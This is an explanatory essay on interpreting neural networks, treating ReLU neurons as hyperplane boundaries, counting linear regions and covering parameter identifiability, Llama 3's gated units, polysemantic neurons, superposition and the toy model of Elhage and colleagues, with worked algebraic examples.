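# Neurons as Hyperplane Boundaries, and What Superposition Does to Reading Them as Features

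## What a neuron computes and what it means to read one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the function, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers little by little until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The function works in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. The first list is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last is the output. A neuron is the unit of a layer that computes one entry in that layer's new list.

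Nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will respond to. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain a trained network by its internal computations, and much of its early work involved examining neurons one at a time to find this out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some of the neurons they had studied come close to this, but many do not, and single-property neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Knowing exactly what a neuron computes helps explain why, and requires only school algebra.

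### A weighted sum and a threshold

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input. It adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. An activation function turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output, or activation. The simplest common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. With x for the list of inputs, w for the list of weights and b for the bias:

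pre-activation = w·x + b

output = max(0, w·x + b)

Here w·x stands for the sum of the products. The neuron is on (also called "active" or "firing") when the pre-activation is positive, and off otherwise.

*Shallow Neural Network* (Münchmeyer and Shiu, 2024), a physics lecture based on Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, starts with a single input, so the network's output can be drawn as a graph. Each neuron's pre-activation is then a straight line. ReLU sets the part below zero to zero, which leaves a joint where the line crosses zero. The example network adds three of these clipped lines, so its graph has up to three joints and four straight segments, each with a different combination of neurons on and off. Without ReLU, the graph would have no joints, because a sum of straight lines is a straight line.

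With two inputs, the joint becomes a line across a plane. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 and bias −5 has pre-activation 3x + 4y − 5 at the point (x, y). Its boundary is the line 3x + 4y = 5, where the pre-activation passes zero and the neuron switches on.

| Input | 3x + 4y | Pre-activation | Output | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −5 | 0 | 1, on the off side |
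| (1, 0) | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.4, on the off side |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 25 | 20 | 20 | 4, on the on side |
| (5, 2.5) | 25 | 20 | 20 | 4, on the on side |
| (−1, 7) | 25 | 20 | 20 | 4, on the on side |

The two weights also make an arrow from the origin to the point (3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5. The arrow crosses the boundary at a right angle at (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1 from the origin, so its tip is 4 past the boundary. The pre-activation at the tip is the arrow's length times that distance, or 5 × 4 = 20. At every point in the plane, the pre-activation is likewise 5 times the distance from the boundary, with distances on the off side counted as negative.

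Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, describes the general case. The inputs that turn a neuron on form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the half-space. The distance from the origin to the boundary is the size of the bias divided by the length of the weight vector (here 5/5 = 1). If the bias is negative, the neuron is off at the origin. Changing only the bias shifts the boundary without tilting it. Rotating the weight vector without changing its length rotates the boundary around the origin.

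Doubling all three numbers, to weights 6 and 8 and bias −10, leaves the boundary where it was but raises the output at (3, 4) from 20 to 40. If the next layer halves the weight it gives to this neuron, the network computes the same function as before. So an output of 20 is meaningful only relative to the same neuron's outputs on other inputs.

The last three rows of the table matter most for interpretation. Moving 2 to the right from (3, 4) adds 6 to the weighted sum, and then moving 1.5 down to (5, 2.5) subtracts 6, so the neuron outputs 20 at both points. It also outputs 20 everywhere else on the line 3x + 4y = 25, including the more distant point (−1, 7). Even more information about the input is lost on the off side, where ReLU outputs zero at every point.

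### Beyond three dimensions

A neuron in a working network may have thousands of inputs, which is too many to draw, but the algebra stays the same. A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a plane in ordinary space. In any number of dimensions, a single linear equation, such as w·x + b = 0, defines one. Hyperplanes are useful here because each one divides its space into two separate sides. A line in three-dimensional space does not do that, since one can go around it.

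*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) studies an image classifier layer that takes 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 numbers as input. For a neuron that took in all of them, the boundary would have 40,767 dimensions, and so would the set of inputs that produce any one positive output, the counterpart of the line 3x + 4y = 25.

### Where the boundary is and where the output goes

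A neuron's boundary lies in its input space, but its output is a coordinate in a different space, its layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in the layer.

Suppose the layer has a second neuron with weights 1 and −1 and bias 0. The input (3, 4) gives 20 on the old neuron and, since 3 − 4 is negative, 0 on the new one, so it becomes the point (20, 0) in activation space. The input (5, 2.5) becomes (20, 2.5), and (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The old neuron gives the first two inputs the same value, but the layer separates them because it keeps information that no single neuron in it keeps. The line 3x + 4y = 5 does not appear as a line in activation space, where the old neuron is the horizontal axis and every input on its off side lands on the vertical axis.

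The confusion is natural because one layer's activation space is the next layer's input space. A neuron in the next layer has a flat boundary in that space, which contains points like (20, 2.5), but the boundary bends when traced back to the original inputs. The word "direction" is also ambiguous. The arrow (3, 4) is a direction in the input space, and it determines which changes to the input raise the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron's axis is a direction in activation space, and the neuron's output is the coordinate along that axis.

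In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the two spaces even differ in size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the relevant part of a layer, the MLP block, as

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The vector h is the current state of the residual stream, a running sum to which each component of the network adds its output. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's weights, b₁ holds the biases, and σ is the activation function. The neurons' boundaries therefore lie in the residual stream's space, while their outputs lie in an activation space that typically has many more dimensions. W₂ maps these outputs to a vector that is added to the residual stream.

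The activation function acts on each axis of that activation space separately, which is not true of the axes of the residual stream. Interpretability researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues typically keep the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. A privileged basis gives researchers a reason to look for meaningful properties along its axes, but it does not guarantee that any property lines up with one.

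The original transformer used ReLU. Many later models use smoother functions or, like Llama 3, gated ones, in which one set of numbers scales another. For those, the clean split into on and off is only an approximation. Black and colleagues expect their geometric arguments to carry over to smooth functions such as GELU, but they too reason with ReLU because straight edges are easier to think about.

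### The vocabulary of meaning

The numbers a neuron computes might correspond to a "feature", the usual word for a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as anything that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. Barez and colleagues instead define it as something inside the network, a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour related to that concept.

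A feature direction is the vector in activation space along which the network represents a feature. On this picture the activation vector h is a sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each f is the strength of one feature in the present input and each w is that feature's direction. If every direction ran along a neuron's axis, reading neurons and reading features would be the same job.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the neuron's activation tracks the strength of a single feature. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features that appear unrelated. People judge whether the features are related, and they may miss a connection if the network uses a property that nobody has named.

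In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. A strong signal on one feature then shows up as a false signal on another, which researchers call interference. Shi and colleagues also require that each feature's strength be recoverable from the layer's vector to within some tolerance, since otherwise any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition.

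Superposition and polysemanticity are different things. Superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, while polysemanticity concerns the angles between those directions and the neuron axes. For example, two perpendicular feature directions at 45 degrees to the axes make both neurons polysemantic without any superposition. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress.

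The most common tool for finding features without relying on individual neurons is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. It converts each vector into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero entries. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and, in the standard version, the total size of the entries, which keeps most of them at zero. Each entry is the output of one SAE unit, and each unit is a candidate feature.

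### Dog noses and metal poles

Black and colleagues give examples of polysemantic neurons in two models. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied often, neuron 233 of layer inception5a seems to respond to a mix of dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats". People usually find such neurons by collecting the images in a dataset that activate a neuron most strongly and noticing that they fall into distinct groups. The paper also shows a neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to words such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

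This is good evidence that the strongest responses are mixed, and rather less than proof of what the neuron does for the network. A collection of top images covers only the extreme end of the neuron's range. It also falls short of the definition that Barez and colleagues use, on which changing the neuron's activation must alter behaviour connected with both concepts. (Anyone who wants to look the neuron up should use the PyTorch version of InceptionV1. It has a normalisation step that the original lacks, so unit 233 of the original may well respond to something else.)

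This neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles because they reach it as different lists of numbers that both produce a large weighted sum, just as (3, 4) and (−1, 7) both give 20. It is harder to explain why training would produce such weights. The layer may represent two features that share the neuron. Noses and poles may have a visual property in common that people have no word for. Or the neuron may do a job that only makes sense together with its neighbours, in which case it is a mistake to look for a meaning in the neuron alone.

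If the neuron with weights 3 and 4 outputs 20, the geometry guarantees that the input is somewhere on the line 3x + 4y = 25. How much more an observer learns depends on which inputs can occur. If the only possible inputs were (1, 0) and (3, 4), an output of 20 would identify the input as (3, 4), but if (5, 2.5) were also possible, the input could be either (3, 4) or (5, 2.5). Real photographs and sentences also fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so a single boundary might separate one meaningful property from everything else that occurs, or it might have noses and poles on the same side.

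## Neurons as cuts and bends in a space

A ReLU neuron changes the slope of its network's function along the neuron's boundary. This is true of every ReLU neuron, including those nobody has been able to describe in words, which suggests a way to understand neurons without concepts. On this geometric view, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles is coherent. It bends the function along a hyperplane, and the bend is there because it reduced the network's errors during training.

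### A change of slope

If the earlier neuron, with weights 3 and 4 and bias −5, has an output weight of 2, it adds nothing to the network's output on its off side and 2(3x + 4y − 5) on its on side. This contribution rises by 6 for each unit step in x and by 8 for each unit step in y. So the slope of the output changes by (6, 8) from the off side to the on side at every point of the line 3x + 4y = 5. Other neurons in the layer change the slope across their own lines, and all these changes add up in the output.

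Fu (2025), in *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that a constant slope change along each neuron's hyperplane characterises networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), at least when the weights are rational and there are no biases. This means that if a function consists of finitely many flat pieces, and its bends extend to full hyperplanes through the origin with a constant slope change along each, then a network with one hidden layer can compute it.

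The bends capture nearly all of the function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) starts from a standard theorem of geometry that the positions and sizes of all the slope changes determine the function up to an affine term. This term is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and it only tilts and shifts the function as a whole. This is the best argument for the geometric view, because it leaves no part of the network's behaviour for a concept to explain.

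The list does not determine which side of a boundary the neuron fires on. For any number z, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so replacing a neuron with its mirror image, which fires on the opposite side, keeps the bend and changes the function only by the tilt z. If other neurons can supply that tilt, the function stays the same. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that this can happen in layers whose inputs are never negative, which includes every layer that follows a ReLU layer, provided that enough neurons in the layer are on for every possible input. This makes it harder to read neurons as detectors, because a neuron in such a layer that fires when some property is present could be replaced by one that fires when it is absent, without changing what the network does.

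### Counting the pieces

Two lines that cross divide a plane into four regions. A third line that crosses both at different points passes through three of those regions and splits each in two, making seven. Each new line adds as many regions as it passes through, so three lines give 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7.

In d dimensions, n hyperplanes make at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For three lines in a plane this is again 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take the formula from a theorem that Zaslavsky published in 1975. Hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point.

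Three neurons have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of on and off, but there are only seven regions. Suppose their pre-activations are x, y and x + y − 1. No input turns on only the third neuron, because two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 1. If n neurons have hyperplanes in general position and the number of input dimensions d is at least n, every combination occurs and there are 2ⁿ regions. When n is much larger than d, the number of regions is close to nᵈ/d!, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

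Within a region no neuron switches on or off, so the network acts as a single affine map there. (Black and colleagues look for meaning in these regions instead of in the boundaries between them.)

### How a later boundary bends

A later neuron's boundary can bend in the input plane even when it is straight in activation space. For example, if the first layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and a second-layer neuron has pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1, the second-layer neuron's boundary in activation space is part of a straight line. In the input plane, the boundary's shape depends on which first-layer neurons are on, so it bends where one of them switches on or off.

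| Part of the input plane | First-layer neurons on | Pre-activation | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y > 0 | both | x + y − 1 | x + y = 1 |
| x > 0, y < 0 | ReLU(x) | x − 1 | x = 1 |
| x < 0, y > 0 | ReLU(y) | y − 1 | y = 1 |
| x < 0, y < 0 | neither | −1 | none |

The boundary comes up from below along x = 1, turns at (1, 0) and runs diagonally to (0, 1), where it turns again and leaves to the left along y = 1. Both turns lie on the axes, which are the boundaries of the first-layer neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove the general rule in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Except for a negligible set of weights, a later neuron's boundary coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region that the earlier layers make, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier boundary.

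This is why the set of inputs at which a later neuron's pre-activation is zero is called a "bent hyperplane". An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern across the neurons of all layers. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements and the Topological Expressiveness*, show that, for almost all weights, the bent hyperplanes divide the input space into cells, and these cells are the activation regions. Each cell is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

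A bent hyperplane can even close on itself. For example, a first layer with the four neurons ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) has outputs that sum to |x| + |y|. A second-layer neuron with pre-activation 1 − |x| − |y| is then active only inside a diamond around the origin. No first-layer neuron can be active only in a bounded region like this, because half-spaces are unbounded.

The diamond required four neurons for two inputs, and enclosing any bounded region requires a hidden layer wider than the input. This follows from an earlier theorem, newly proved by Grigsby and Lindsey, about networks with at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input. The set of inputs on which the output of such a network exceeds a threshold is either empty or unbounded. A later neuron's pre-activation is the output of a smaller network, so the theorem applies to it too. If the layers before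 a neuron are all this narrow, the neuron cannot respond only to one bounded cluster of inputs, whatever its weights.

The second-layer neuron also affects where crossing an earlier boundary changes the slope of the output. Suppose the network with the bent boundary outputs ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1). Crossing the horizontal axis upward at x = 2 changes the slope by (0, 1). Crossing it at x = 0.5 changes nothing, because the second-layer neuron is off on both sides. In a network with a single hidden layer, the slope change would be the same all along the line y = 0, so no such network could compute this function.

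### Folding the space

Exclusive-or is a small problem that shows how neurons combine. Its inputs are two binary digits, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One neuron cannot be on for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and off for (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the neuron is off at (0, 0), its bias b is not positive. If it is on at (1, 0) and (0, 1), then w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Subtracting b, which is not positive, cannot make this sum smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive and the neuron is on at (1, 1), where it should be off.

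Two neurons are enough:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

gives 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The neurons share the boundary x = y and are on at opposite sides of it. Their sum is |x − y|, which folds the plane along the diagonal so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) land on the same value. Neither neuron detects exclusive-or. One is on when x is larger and one when y is larger, and the property that interests us first appears in the sum.

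Montúfar and colleagues attribute the power of deep networks to folds of this kind. A layer can send several parts of its input space to the same values, so whatever later layers do with those values is repeated in each part. For example, a second-layer neuron with pre-activation |x − y| − ½ has a single threshold, but its boundary in the input plane is two parallel lines, one on each side of the diagonal. The four sides of the diamond are likewise four copies of one straight cut.

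Repeated folding multiplies the copies. Consider layers of two neurons, each combined into the number

2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, this number rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Feeding it through a second, identical layer produces two peaks, and a third layer produces four. After ten layers, 20 neurons have produced a function with 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1. Twenty neurons in a single layer could make at most 21 pieces on the whole line.

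Montúfar and colleagues use a more general construction to prove that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. They also show that N neurons can never make more than 2ᴺ regions, because each region needs its own activation pattern. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) shows that a network with L layers of n neurons each and at least n/3 inputs can, with the right weights, make a number of regions of the order of 2 to the power ⅔Ln or more, compared with a maximum of 2 to the power Ln.

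### How many regions networks really have

These figures are maxima over all possible weights, and the weights in the folding example were very carefully chosen. Hanin and Rolnick asked instead how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, they prove that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

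(T·N)ᵈ / d!

in any sufficiently large cube of inputs. T is a constant that depends on how steep the pre-activations are and how tightly the biases cluster. Given T, the number of layers makes no difference. Compare an upper limit on the maximum that *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites from earlier work, which is of the order of n to the power Ld for L layers of width n. There the depth is in the exponent.

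The gap is large even for a small network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons. A lower bound from Serra and colleagues' proof implies that some choice of weights gives this network more than 24 million regions. Hanin and Rolnick predict about 96²/2 = 4,608, close to the maximum of 4,657 for 96 neurons in a single layer.

The explanation is simplest along a straight line through the input space. A new region begins wherever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, so for one neuron to create many regions, its pre-activation must cross zero many times. That takes either very steep slopes or precise coordination between the bias and the weights of earlier layers, which random weights are unlikely to provide. In an earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick had also found that weights producing close to the maximum number of regions are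 fragile, and that a small random change to them removes most of the regions. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that any given number of regions survives a sufficiently small change, so the weights that produce it occupy a nonzero volume of weight space. These statements can both be true, but the second offers little reassurance if the change has to be tiny.

Training does not choose weights at random, so it might still find those special ones. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks of various shapes for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near N²/2, dipped slightly and then recovered, but never grew exponentially.

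Classifying digits may be too easy to need many regions, so the researchers randomised some of the MNIST labels, which forces a network to memorise examples that follow no rule. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. The number of regions rose as the network memorised more, but it stayed within a small multiple of the predicted 4,608. Beyond a certain point the task became too hard and training failed. Different learning rates and initial weight scales led to the same conclusion.

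I would put more weight on these experiments than on the theorem, at least for trained networks, 

because the proof does not guarantee that T stays moderate as the weights change. The experiments have a limit of their own, however. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a network of 96 neurons has far fewer neurons than inputs. In that case the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ, which is no restriction at all. The finding that networks have few regions therefore concerns inputs with few dimensions, or lines and planes through larger input spaces.

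The boundary of a neuron in a later layer crosses a typical line about as often as the boundary of a neuron in the first layer does. Reading a later neuron as a single cut, although a bent one, is therefore more accurate than the folding example would suggest.

### What the bends reveal about the weights

It matters whether a function determines the boundaries of the neurons that compute it. If networks with quite different neurons could compute the same function, there would be less reason to look for meaning in any one set of neurons.

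Rescaling a neuron or reordering the neurons within a layer leaves a network's function unchanged if the next layer compensates. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a network's parameters (its weights and biases) identifiable if every other choice that computes the same function differs only in these ways. They prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open set of identifiable parameters, so small enough changes to these parameters leave them identifiable.

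The number of independent ways to vary the function is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, nine in the hidden layer and four in the output layer. Scaling removes one degree of freedom for each hidden neuron, which leaves ten.

Other parameters are not identifiable, even in networks from which one could not remove a single neuron. Gegenfurtner and colleagues trace part of the reason to boundaries that later layers hide. The simplest case has one input:

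ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(x − 1)

In the network ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), the first neuron switches on at x = 0, but the output bends only at x = 1. Moving the first neuron's boundary to −3 and adjusting the next bias gives ReLU(ReLU(x + 3) − 4), which is the same function. A researcher examining the first neuron in each network would correctly report different thresholds, but the output doesn't bend at either one.

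By contrast, a first-layer boundary is fixed if some second-layer neuron is on somewhere along it. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove this for networks with two hidden layers and typical weights. Any other typical network of the same shape that computes the same function must have that boundary too.

They also estimate what share of the parameters in a ball around zero is identifiable when the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. The estimate is between 99.0 and 99.5 percent with ten neurons in each hidden layer, and between 37.5 and 77 percent with two. These percentages cover all possible parameters, and training might favour the ones that aren't identifiable.

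This is a better reason to study neurons than convenience. In most of these networks, replacing the first-layer neurons with a different set would change the function. But the theorems apply only when two networks agree on every possible input, including images of pure static. Two image classifiers that agree on all real photographs, the inputs an interpreter cares about, might still have different boundaries.

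Finding all the boundaries also takes a lot of computation. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) gives an algorithm that maps every region and how the regions meet. It starts from the corners where boundaries intersect, because two networks can have identical lists of activation patterns while their regions fit together differently. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons but exponentially with the number of inputs, so a complete map is infeasible for a layer with thousands of inputs. One of the paper's examples has three inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 8 neurons.

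### Boundaries in a language model

Language models today differ from these networks in several ways. Llama 3, a family of models whose code Meta has published, is a convenient example because it combines four of the differences: a smooth activation function, gated units, normalised inputs and no biases. Leaving out the normalisation, its MLP block computes

W₂ (SiLU(W₁h) × W₃h)

where the multiplication pairs up the entries of the two lists.

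SiLU is the smooth function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its slope goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as z goes from −5 to 5, changing fastest at zero, so the boundary becomes a band. For a neuron with weights 3 and 4, whose pre-activation changes by 5 per unit of distance, the band extends about 1 to either side of the old line. Montúfar and colleagues note that any activation function with distinctive behaviour at zero marks out the same hyperplanes, so the boundary still has a location. But scaling the weights and bias is no longer harmless, because doubling them halves the width of the band, and no adjustment in the next layer can undo that.

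The gate makes a bigger difference because it gives each neuron two weight vectors, one from W₁ and one from W₃, and so two hyperplanes. The symbols g and u denote the two weighted sums.

| g | u | Output with a ReLU gate | Output with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0.72 |

The hyperplane g = 0 roughly separates on from off, and u = 0 separates positive outputs from negative ones. A neuron like this can respond strongly in two opposite ways, so explaining it requires knowing what sets the sign of its output as well as what turns it on. With a ReLU gate, the slope change across g = 0 is no longer constant. It is proportional to u, so it is large far from the hyperplane u = 0 and vanishes where the two hyperplanes meet. On the on side, the output is a product of two sums, so the function is curved there and the regions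 no longer have affine maps.

Before the MLP block, Llama 3 divides the vector h by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. In the 8-billion-parameter version, h has 4,096 entries, so the division makes its length very close to √4,096 = 64, whatever it was before. All inputs therefore lie near the surface of a sphere. The learned scales stretch this sphere along the coordinate axes, but one can absorb them into the MLP's weights.

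Since there are no biases, every hyperplane passes through the origin and cuts the sphere into two equal halves. A gate need not be on for half of all real text, though, because real inputs may not spread evenly over the sphere. If they all share a roughly constant component, the weight on that component acts like a bias. Hanin and Rolnick show that in an ordinary ReLU network with zero biases, the regions are cones that spread out from the origin, and there are never more of them than there would be with biases. For instance, three lines through the origin make six regions, while three lines that don't all have to pass through it can make seven.

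The neuron still has a flat boundary in the space that feeds it, but the boundary is softened and has a second one beside it. The exact results about regions and identifiable parameters do not carry over automatically. Hanin and Rolnick expected their count to hold for residual networks, in which layers add to a running sum, but they had not verified the details and still assumed ReLU. When a later neuron's boundary is traced back through smooth and normalised layers, it curves where it would otherwise turn a corner.

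### A boundary has no label

If x and y are the positions of two switches that control the same staircase light, the exclusive-or network computes whether the light is on. The same network computes whether two reviewers disagree if x and y are their verdicts. The weights, the shared boundary and the fold are identical in both cases, so a researcher could not tell from studying them whether the network is about switches or reviewers.

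A supporter of the geometric view can correctly reply that the network works without the label, and that the label adds nothing when predicting an output from an input. But people usually examine a network's internals to learn something else, such as whether a classifier relies on the dog or on its lead, and that question is about properties of the world.

The same gap remains for the neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles. The equation of its hyperplane does not show why noses and poles, rather than noses and teapots, lie together on the side where the neuron is active. That depends on how the earlier layers arrange all three in the neuron's input space.

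## Features as directions that share neurons

On the direction view, dog noses and metal poles are features with different directions in the layer's activation space. Both directions point partly along the same neuron's axis, so either feature raises that neuron's output. The full activation vectors still differ, because other neurons respond differently to noses and to poles. A neuron looks mixed because it is only one coordinate of the space, and the features are directions that can involve many coordinates.

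Superposition is one possible explanation for why training would produce feature directions that don't align with the neuron axes. When a layer has more features than neurons, there aren't enough axes for each feature to have its own.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The direction view depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that every activation vector h in a trained network is approximately a weighted sum of fixed feature directions, h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. Elhage and colleagues divide this into two claims. The first is that activations break down into features that can be understood independently, and the second is that each feature corresponds to a direction. The strengths f may be complicated functions of the pixels or words. Only the step from the strengths to the activation vector is linear, so doubling a feature's strength doubles its contribution whatever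 else is in the input.

The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. Another reason to expect directions is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if its weights point along the feature's direction. A feature stored nonlinearly would take more layers to extract.

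The hypothesis has exceptions. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along a curve and some concepts take up several dimensions. It is still unclear how common these cases are.

Whether two directions overlap also depends on how angles are measured. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) discusses superposition alongside a proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as the language of a text and the gender of a person in it can. They measure angles with a dot product corrected for the covariance of the vectors that a language model uses to choose its next word, which makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions of their proofs, but the proposal shows that an overlap between two particular directions is weak evidence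 of crowding, since another way of measuring might remove it. No way of measuring can remove every overlap when there are more directions than dimensions, though, because an m-dimensional space holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

### Room for many directions

A space of m dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions. If we pick a unit vector at random, its dot product with a unit vector along an axis is one of its coordinates. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the squared dot product averages 1/m. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in the smaller Llama 3 model, a typical overlap is therefore 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016.

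Large overlaps are very rare. The probability that two random unit vectors overlap by more than ε, in either direction, is at most

2 e^(−mε²/2)

N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the limit is below 1 as long as N is below e^(mε²/4). In 4,096 dimensions, that allows about 28,000 directions for a limit of 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for a limit of 0.2. Elhage and colleagues cite this exponential growth as a reason to think superposition is plausible.

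Many small overlaps can add up to a large one. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs. With 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 5.8 per direction on average, compared with 1 for the direction's own signal. If every feature were active at once, the interference would usually exceed the signal. The scheme can only work if few features are active at a time, which is why sparsity (how often a feature is absent) is important in what follows.

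### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up data in which they knew the features. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

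h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so h is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … The transpose Wᵀ uses the same directions for reading. Output unit i takes the dot product of wᵢ with h, adds its bias and applies ReLU. The table of numbers WᵀW therefore contains the overlap of every pair of directions. Training minimises

Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over the inputs. Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It stands in for the fact that some features help a network more than others, as floppy ears help a classifier that has to distinguish breeds of dog.

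With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, the model without a ReLU always represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when the features were always active. As the features became rarer, it began to represent more than five, first adding less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important still had dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition. With five features and two dimensions, the model represented two features when they were always active, four when each was absent 80 percent of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, at 90 percent.

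To explain this, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the linear version as roughly

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but once the dimensions are full it raises the second by at least as much, so the linear model never gains. With the ReLU, and a single feature active at full strength, each term of the second sum becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps now cost nothing, and a negative bias makes small positive ones free as well. The sparser the features, the larger the share of non-empty inputs that have only one active feature.

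Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, two features in one dimension, with each feature either 0 or 1 and active with probability p. The features have the directions 1 and −1, so the stored value h is the first feature minus the second, and they are read as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because h is then zero. This happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the average total error is 2p². Storing one feature and reading the other as always absent gives an average error of p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Guessing the missing feature's average value would be a fairer alternative, with an error of p(1 − p), and sharing then has the lower error when p is below a third instead of a half. The best linear reading of the shared dimension accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however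 rare the features are. A researcher who tests for a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, might therefore wrongly conclude that it is absent.

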